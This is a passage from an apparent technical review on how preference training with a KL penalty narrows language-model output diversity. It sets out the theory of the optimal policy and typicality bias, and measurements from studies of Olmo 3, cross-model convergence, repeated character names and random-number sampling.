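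When both answers are good, narrowing the output doesn't correct a mistake. If raters are almost evenly split between two synonyms, the best policy still uses one of them nearly all the time. Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, and it can't learn this from a model that always outputs the more popular dish. Korbak and colleagues add that the full distribution is useful even in translation and summarisation, where one good output may be enough, because its spread indicates how uncertain the model is and the most probable output is often poor.

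Slocum and colleagues blame the loss of diversity on the KL penalty. This sounds odd, because the penalty is the only part of the objective that resists collapse. Their point is that it does two jobs:

−β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

The first term favours variety, since H is the policy's entropy. The second favours answers that were likely under the reference model. β scales both, so a developer who lowers it to let the policy move away from the reference model also weakens the incentive for variety. The policy therefore amplifies majorities because rewards are divided by a small β, and removing the penalty altogether would amplify them further.

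### Imbalance inherited from the reference model

So far the reference model has treated both answers alike. When it doesn't, its bias carries over to the trained policy. Xiao and colleagues describe this with a formula for two answers. Let q be the reference model's probability for the first answer, counting only these two, and p the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 1, the best policy gives the first answer a share of

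qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

The policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the reference model favours one answer by 99 to 1 and raters favour the other by 4 to 1, the policy still favours the first by about 25 to 1. As q approaches 0 or 1, so does the policy's share, whatever the raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

The table gives the best policy's probability for the first answer at three values of β.

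| Raters who prefer it | Its share under the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| 51% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 36% |
| 80% | 1% | 3.9% | 99.99% | over 99.9999% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A large β preserves the reference model's imbalance, and a small one exaggerates the raters' preferences. An intermediate value can reproduce the raters' split for one pair. In the fourth row, β = 0.23 would give the answer 80%. But the second row needs β = 1 for the same result, and a real model has to handle millions of pairs with different imbalances, so no single β reproduces the raters' split for all of them.

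GX-Chen and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulation with 100 possible answers. Two groups of answers had high rewards: the more common group had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one 1.0. The formula predicts that the policy will switch from the common group to the rare one when β falls below 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the common group at β = 0.15 and the rare group at β = 0.10.

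Xiao and colleagues looked for evidence in two language models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. They drew two answers to each prompt and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between them. One answer usually had nearly all of the probability, whereas the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. They take this as a sign that preference collapse happens in practice.

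The measurement is weaker evidence than it appears, because longer answers have far lower probabilities. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a 100-token answer is 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as likely as a 150-token one simply because it is shorter. Xiao and colleagues mention length as a possible cause.

Lopsided probabilities for a pair of texts also don't show that a model has dropped a minority opinion. Suppose a model recommends coffee half the time, always in the same sentence, and tea the other half, in a thousand equally likely sentences. The coffee sentence then has 99.9% of the combined probability when compared with any one tea sentence, although the model recommends the two drinks equally often.

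Training also changed the models in this experiment very little. With β = 1, standard RLHF ended at a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.01 for Llama-2-7B and 0.00 for OPT-1.3B, apparently averaged over tokens. Almost all of the imbalance was therefore present before RLHF began. This fits the claim that the KL penalty passes on an existing imbalance, but the experiment did not show RLHF creating one.

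### Equal rewards leave rare answers rare

The last row of the table shows the case where raters have no preference. When two answers have the same reward, the reward term in the ratio is zero at every β, so π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) equals π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂). For example, the cat names Ash and Misty from the first section have equal rewards, and their reference probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20. With β = 0.5, the probabilities fall to 0.18 and 0.12, but Ash is still one and a half times as likely as Misty.

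Exact ties are common when a program checks the answers, as in mathematics, where every correct solution typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose a model finds a common correct solution 30% of the time, a rare correct one 2% of the time, and fails the other 68%. Lowering β shifts probability from the failures to the two correct solutions in proportion to their original shares. The common solution approaches 94% and the rare one 6%, so the ratio between them stays at 15 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of training never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one, however small β is.

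They count this as a form of mode collapse, because they want the target to give all high-reward answers a high probability. But it is a milder problem than the amplification of small preferences. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps exactly the variety that the reference model had among correct answers, and it gives the rare one more probability than before. Korbak and colleagues defend the same kind of target, arguing that a filter causes no degeneration if it removes unacceptable texts and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If training on tied rewards makes a model's correct answers less varied, the cause is something other than the exact optimum.

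Dropping the penalty, by setting β to 0, also removes the part of the objective that keeps the policy near the original ratio of correct answers. A policy that alternates between the correct answers then earns the same reward as one that always repeats the same correct answer.

### Why "mode-seeking" is a misleading explanation

A popular explanation for narrow outputs is the direction of the KL divergence. KL(π‖p), with the policy π first, is the reverse KL, and KL(p‖π) is the forward KL. Textbooks illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution p with two humps. The reverse KL heavily penalises placing probability where p has almost none, such as the valley between the humps, so the best curve covers only one hump. The forward KL penalises missing any part of p, so the best curve stretches over both humps and the valley. This is why researchers call the reverse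 KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering". *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) applies this explanation to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, attributing the concentration of trained policies to the reverse KL that the training implicitly minimises.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the picture depends on fitting a single bell curve, which can't match two humps. A distribution flexible enough to match p exactly can bring the divergence to zero in either direction, so both directions have the same solution, p. Maximising reward minus the KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π\*), as the derivation of the best policy showed. A sufficiently flexible policy therefore ends at π\*, and it is narrow only if π\* is narrow.

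Changing the direction of the penalty gives a different target instead of a guarantee of variety. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is

π\*(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here, too, answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio. Unequal rewards have a weaker effect than under the exponential formula, but a small β still magnifies them. In the example with a 51% preference, β = 0.01 gives the majority answer 89% with the forward penalty and 98% with the reverse. With β = 0.001, the forward penalty gives it 99%. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* puts the conclusion in these terms: under common settings, both directions tend to define targets concentrated in one high-reward region. Xiao and colleagues reached a related result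 for a broad family of divergences. Replacing the KL divergence with another member of the family still multiplies the reference probabilities by a function of the reward, so the reference model's imbalance remains.

The objection assumes that the policy can represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when it can't, the reverse KL does cause mode collapse. The ideal target for right-or-wrong rewards is the reference model with all wrong answers removed. A language model always gives wrong answers some probability, which makes its reverse KL from that target infinite, so the standard objective can't target it directly. A policy that can't match the target closely has to trade coverage of the correct answers against the risk of wrong ones, and minimising the reverse KL favours a few safe answers. The paper also cites experiments in which objectives closer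 to the forward KL gave more varied outputs but somewhat lower precision.

Both accounts can therefore be right about different models. A language model can match far more targets than a bell curve can, but not all of them. Nobody has measured how much of the narrowing in a large model comes from the target and how much from the model's inability to match it.

### When the answers "1" and "2" earn the same reward

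An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows both the strength and the limits of the exact solution. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write the answer in a fixed format. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several values of β from 0.001 upwards and several random seeds.

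Most runs learned the task and reached an average reward close to 1. All but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training. Under the same settings, many runs that used a modified reward from the paper kept both numbers, so the model could produce either.

The two numbers earned equal rewards, so the exact solution would have kept their original ratio. This explains why training did not correct the original bias towards 1, but not why the bias grew. The runs therefore collapsed further than a perfect optimiser would have.

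One reason may be that the objective hardly distinguishes between a balanced policy and a collapsed one. Suppose the reference model splits its valid answers 60–40 in favour of the number 1. Always answering 1 adds −log 0.6, or 0.51, to the KL divergence. With β = 0.001, the penalty for this is about 0.0005, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer. Once a run has drifted to one number, the KL penalty pulls it only very weakly back towards the original split.

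Another reason is that reinforcement learning reinforces an answer more often if the policy already gives it more often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that adjusts one logit per answer, has no sampling noise and maximises the average reward. They find that the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

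d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Two correct answers have the same a, so while the policy still makes mistakes, the more common one gains faster.

For example, suppose a policy answers 1 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.3 and something invalid with probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.9, so both valid answers have an advantage of 0.1, and the log-odds of 1 against 2 grow at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If we follow the equation until the probability of an invalid answer has fallen to 0.1%, 1 goes from twice as likely as 2 to about ten times as likely. Both answers earn the same reward, so 1 gains only because it started with a higher probability.

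Sinha and colleagues also trained a policy to move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. When trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous sections, the policy concentrated on one region even with an added incentive for entropy. Random initialisation and sampling noise were enough to make it favour one region over the others.

Their conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation is too strong if the KL penalty is part of the objective. With a positive β, the objective has a single maximum, where equally good answers are back in their original ratio, so exact training would eventually undo the drift. But this can take a long time when the pull towards that ratio is as weak as in the example above, and developers stop training long before then.

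### Raters who prefer familiar text

The analysis so far takes raters' preferences as given. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the preferences themselves favour a narrow set of answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more when they have seen them before, and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to read. If raters behave this way, they will tend to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

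They model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, and α measures the strength of the bias. The log-probability under a base model, which has learned to predict large amounts of ordinary text, stands in for how typical the answer is. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives exp(α log π₀(y)/β), which equals π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Combined with the π₀(y) already in the formula, the result is

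π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. The KL penalty preserves the probability ratios between equally good answers when their rewards are tied, but typicality bias makes those ratios more extreme.

If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Suppose the four cat names are equally good, so only the bias separates them. Squaring the reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum of 0.30 gives the new distribution.

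| | Smoky | Ash | Misty | Pebble | Effective number of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Exponent 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| Exponent 11 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.2 |

In the last row, α is ten times β. All four names are equally good, yet the policy nearly always outputs Smoky.

#### Testing for the bias

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher likelihood tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gave α = 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Going from one standard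 deviation below the average difference in likelihood to one above it raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

A second test used five base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more likely one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This test did not hold correctness fixed, so some preferred answers may have been more likely because they were better. One dataset, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements instead of people's, so its result can't come directly from human psychology.

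Even in HelpSteer, a clear, well-organised answer can deserve a higher helpfulness score than an equally correct but muddled one. A base model will probably also assign the clear answer a higher probability, so some of the measured α may reflect the raters' good judgement.

#### Why the measured value does not fit the formula

The measured α can't be put directly into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, that substitution would give an exponent of 6.7, enough to remove nearly all variety.

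The difference is large for answers of normal length. Suppose two 200-token answers have average log-likelihoods that differ by 0.1. The measured bias gives the more typical one a reward advantage of 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.057. Their total log-probabilities differ by 20, so using α = 0.57 in the formula would give an advantage of 11.4, which is 200 times too large. The correct α for answers of this length is 0.57 / 200, or about 0.003. The exponent is then 1.03 with β = 0.1, and nearly 4 with β = 0.001. No single exponent applies to answers of different lengths, because their total log-probabilities are divided by different numbers of tokens.

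On these figures, typicality bias would have little effect at the upper end of the usual range of β and a large effect at very low values. The derivation also uses the same model, π₀, to measure typicality and as the reference in the KL penalty. In practice, the reference is usually a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and its typical answers may differ from a base model's. The evidence for a positive α is good, but neither test involved training a policy on data with the bias removed, so it is unknown how much of the narrowing in real models comes from typicality bias.

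### Possible answers that almost never appear

One reply to all of these arguments is that the KL penalty makes true collapse impossible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a formal version. If the reference model gives every answer some probability and β is positive, then exp(r(y)/β) is positive for every answer. The best policy is unique and gives every answer a nonzero probability. The paper concludes that the trained model can't collapse to a few answers.

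The mathematics is correct, but a positive probability can still be too small to matter. In the example with an 80–20 preference and β = 0.1, the minority's answer has a probability of about one in a million, so a user would have to ask about 700,000 times to have an even chance of seeing it. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

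A large enough β does keep the outputs varied, but it preserves bad answers along with good ones. When GX-Chen and colleagues raised β in simulations, the policy spread over more of the high-reward answers but also left more probability on low-reward ones. Varied outputs are also guaranteed only at the exact optimum, and the "1 or 2" runs collapsed even though β was positive in all of them.

### Training that stops early

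Developers rarely train a policy all the way to the exact optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias but argue that it can't remove it, because the optimum itself is biased. The amount of narrowing depends on how far the policy moves towards that optimum, which the KL divergence limits.

Suppose the reference model gives a 200-token answer a log-probability of −100. A policy that always gives this answer has a KL divergence of 100 from the reference model. If training stops at a divergence of 10, the policy can give the answer a probability of at most about 10%. A policy that stays close to its starting point therefore cannot collapse onto one exact text, even if the optimal policy would.

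Collapse onto one kind of text requires much less divergence. If 1% of the reference model's stories begin with a certain opening, a policy can begin every story that way at a divergence of log 100, or 4.6, and still vary everything that follows. If training stops early, a policy can therefore lose most of its variety in content while its wording still varies between samples. Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

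The effect can be mild in practice, as in the chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for three passes over 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a separate reward model. They then drew ten answers to each open-ended test prompt. The table compares the starting model with versions trained by two standard reinforcement learning methods.

| | Variety of wording (n-grams) | Variety of meaning (embedding distance) | Distinct answers out of ten |
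|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| After GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| After RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |

The variety of meaning fell by about an eighth, and the variety of wording rose. The number of distinct answers hardly changed, with differences well within the standard error of about 0.25. The starting model had already gone through post-training, and only about four of its ten answers were distinct, so it may already have lost much of its variety.

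The exact optimum therefore doesn't predict how varied a trained model's outputs will be. The chat model's outputs stayed far more varied than an optimum with a small β would suggest, while those of the models that chose between 1 and 2 became less varied than their optima would suggest.

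## How much diversity do models lose, and at which stage of training?

In the most detailed measurements so far, fully trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model kept about a third of the variety of meaning in the base model's answers. Nearly all of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning in one version, but DPO caused about a third of the loss in another.

Earlier studies tended to attribute the loss of diversity to a single stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues list papers that attribute it to DPO in storytelling, to the reward step in creative tasks, and to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. Kirk and colleagues (2023, discussed in the next section) found less variety after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. These studies used different models and training data, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the data explains their results.

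### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all descended from the same base model by one of three routes.

- Think goes through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model. It gets a second round of supervised fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
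- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. There are six versions, with different rewards or lengths of training.

The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and measured the embedding distance between them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

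| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The figure of −38 for Instruct is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning. The first round, shared with Think, removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Training on broader data in the second round restored 24 percentage points. DPO then removed almost as much as the second round had restored.

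These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table follows the embedding distance for Instruct on three of them.

| Task | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | DPO's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 | 71% |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 15% |
| Contested values | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 14% |

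On news summaries, DPO caused most of the loss of diversity in Instruct. In Think, supervised fine-tuning had already cut the distance on the same task to 0.083, and DPO lowered it only to 0.059. Preference training is thus one of several causes of lost diversity, and how much it contributes depends on how much diversity the earlier training data left in the model.

Karouzos and colleagues believe the Think model lost diversity so early because its fine-tuning data came from only two models, which write alike. Their comparison is consistent with this but can't prove it, because Instruct began from a Think checkpoint and the two training routes also used different preference pairs. A cleaner test would vary only the number of source models.

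The RL-Zero result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because the RL-Zero models also improved much less than Think and Instruct. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Their stories beat the base model's in only about half of comparisons, compared with more than 97% for Think and Instruct. None of the RL-Zero rewards concerned story quality, so there was little pressure on the stories to change. The kind of reward also mattered. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the code versions kept 88%. Reinforcement learning could still greatly reduce diversity after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On GSM8K, it lowered Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

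### Fewer ideas or fewer mistakes?

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, but this loss of variety is harmless. To separate it from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the embedding distance once for all 16 answers and once for the correct ones only. If the distance falls by 0.20 for all answers and by 0.10 for the correct ones, half of the loss is narrowing among correct answers.

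Researchers measured how much of the lost diversity was among correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. The share was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as keeping to a set format, and 57% to 64% in mathematics. On two sets of Python problems, it was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval, where nearly all the lost diversity was among failed programs. Stories and answers to contested questions can't be checked for correctness in this way, so the method can't show how much of their lost diversity was harmless.

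The answers lost much more variety in meaning than in wording. The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 distinct answers out of 16 to about 1.8, while the n-gram measure held steady or rose. Another measure uses a model to classify whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. On questions about contested values, Think scored above 1 and Instruct scored below 1. Think's answers were close together in embedding space but still disagreed on balance. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these disagreements reflected different viewpoints or mere inconsistency.

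Think models write out a chain of thought before they answer. To test whether this format was making their answers more alike, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, but on most tasks the answers were no more varied than before. The researchers conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights, and that users can't undo it by switching the reasoning off.

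Their results for summaries fit this conclusion less well. Without the reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on news articles and from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353. But the quality of the news summaries also dropped sharply, so much of the regained variety may come from bad summaries.

### How much of the narrowing is already in the base model?

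Other open models also lose diversity before preference training begins. *I've Seen How This Goes* found a statistically significant fall in OLMo-2-7B's output diversity at each of the three training stages after the base model. The comparison used answers of matched length, so length does not explain the fall.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied two open model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only a little. The requests with the most uniform answers were largely the same at every stage.

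The small effect of DPO seems to contradict the results for Instruct, but part of the difference comes from how they are reported. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO lowered Instruct's embedding distance from 0.170 to 0.120 on a set of general instructions. This is a 29% drop, but the same change looks minor when expressed as a rise in similarity from 0.83 to 0.88.

Fortier and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences that the base model already has. They asked three base models to complete a sentence that began by announcing a metaphor about time, and the completions varied, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%. The added words made the text look like a chat assistant's reply, which was enough to narrow the output without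 further training.

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including one new metaphor for each of five topics. When the new metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it compared time to a sandwich or nostalgia to a cupcake, the model did not adopt it. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong, since five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it, and commercial datasets are large enough to contain many near-copies. The experiments still show that a model can favour a narrow range of assistant-style answers before fine-tuning. The KL penalty in preference training would then tend to preserve that bias.

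### Similar answers from different developers

The best-known evidence of narrow outputs comes from finished models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

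How striking these numbers are depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole collection, but in the current version of the paper they describe this range as only a guide to the scale. Two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how much this matters. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they compared pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study's test of a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The models still converge after the correction,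 but far less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

The reanalysis also corrected the most famous example from Jiang and colleagues, who reported that metaphors about time formed two visible groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the 43 models' metaphors by content, 90% used a river and 3% a weaver. The metaphors were therefore more concentrated than two equal groups would be, although many rarer ones also appeared. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

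It is unclear how much of the concentration is peculiar to models, because people have also compared time to a river since antiquity and nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Recurring names and favourite numbers

Names and numbers are easier to count than ideas, and they give a more direct measure of concentration. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving simple story requests to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88% of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in recent English-language novels. Raters' taste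 for familiar text does not obviously explain this, since these words are rare in ordinary fiction.

Olmo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for a source of the pattern. About 4% of the stories in its post-training data contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% among the preferred answers used for DPO, and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. The later stages may therefore have reinforced the pattern, although more than two thirds of the stories with these words were in the supervised fine-tuning data. Testing this would require retraining the model without those stories.

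The favoured names change from one model version to the next. *The Ghost Couple*, a 2026 study of names in Claude's output, found "Elena Vasquez" in 73% of responses from one version of Claude Sonnet 4. It also reports that the name faded in later versions and that an earlier generation had favoured "Elena Rodriguez".

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured name repetition in 20 models and four languages. A model's most frequent name typically accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters. Leo was the most frequent name in the French stories, at 16.6% of characters, compared with 0.7% of births in France. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the models repeated other names instead, such as Hemlock in Google's Gemma 3. Turning on a model's reasoning mode did not reduce the repetition,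 which agrees with most of the chain-of-thought results for Olmo 3.

Models most obviously concentrate on one answer when asked to choose at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts. When told to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A every time, although it could correctly describe the 70–30 split when asked.

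Describing the split was easy because the prompt contained it, so a test with real opinion surveys is more informative. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer as 100 different people and, separately, to estimate the distribution of answers in a single reply. They scored both by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The estimate was off by 0.22 on average and the simulated answers by 0.46. The simulated answers therefore understated how much information the model had about public opinion.

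They then used the same score to follow OLMo-2 through training on five simple sampling tasks. The average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised the error by about the same amount. The error can also rise without preference training. In a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

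More training does not always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 that was trained extensively on more code, but not trained to follow instructions, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than the original base model's 0.20. The instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54.

### Some models are too varied

Most of these studies treat a loss of variety as the thing to look for. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, instead ask whether a model is as varied as the people it is meant to imitate. They compare the probability that two independent answers match:

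C = Σ π(y)²

The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the human value. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. Suppose cat owners choose names with the reference probabilities from the first section, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Two owners choose the same name with probability 0.30, and two answers from the best policy with β = 0.5 match with probability 0.50, so R is about 1.7.

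The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three opinion surveys, three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the programs and found median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, while both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

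Some of the excess variety in code may come from errors. The human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Karouzos and colleagues found that failed programs accounted for most of the base model's variety on HumanEval, and the same could be true here.

Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median was within 10% of the human level. Small amounts of data could move a ratio further from 1, though. For the model that started closest to the human level, the ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before falling back.

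Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two values of C is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that learns its target distribution well must therefore also learn that distribution's variety. This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which fine-tuning on the output of two models narrowed the answers and fine-tuning on broader data partly restored their variety. Supervised fine-tuning can produce narrow or varied outputs depending on the examples, whereas the exact solution in preference training favours high-reward answers even with plentiful data.

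### Temperature and prompts

The measured loss of diversity also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens appear. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour the likely tokens.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Using the same temperature for every model makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it can change the percentages. We can see how in the cat-name example if we treat each name as a single token.

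| Temperature | Effective names, reference model | Effective names, best policy with β = 0.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 46% |

Both rows compare the same two models, but the loss appears 1.5 times as large at the lower temperature. A figure such as 62% for Think therefore applies only to the settings used to measure it.

Raising the temperature does not reliably restore diversity. In some of Jang and colleagues' sampling tasks, GPT-4o's most likely token had a logit more than 14 units above the next token's. A 70–30 split between the two requires a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and high temperatures can make longer answers incoherent.

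The wording of the prompt can also change the result. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, using a plain request and five others that encouraged originality. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Measuring diversity with a single wording therefore gives an incomplete picture of what a model can produce. A later section considers prompts that encourage originality as a remedy.

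In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a model's default answer from its ability to give a different one on request. They trained models to favour one side of everyday choices that reflect cultural values, such as individual freedom against loyalty to a group. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt expressed no preference. At first they could still argue for the other side when told to, but this ability declined with further training. With DPO and RLHF, this ability declined more when the constraint keeping the model close to its starting point was weaker.

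In most failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default largely unchanged. The experiment's training data always favoured one side, which is more extreme than ordinary preference data, so the results don't show how much of this ability commercial models have lost.

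## Does the loss of diversity harm generalisation and usefulness?

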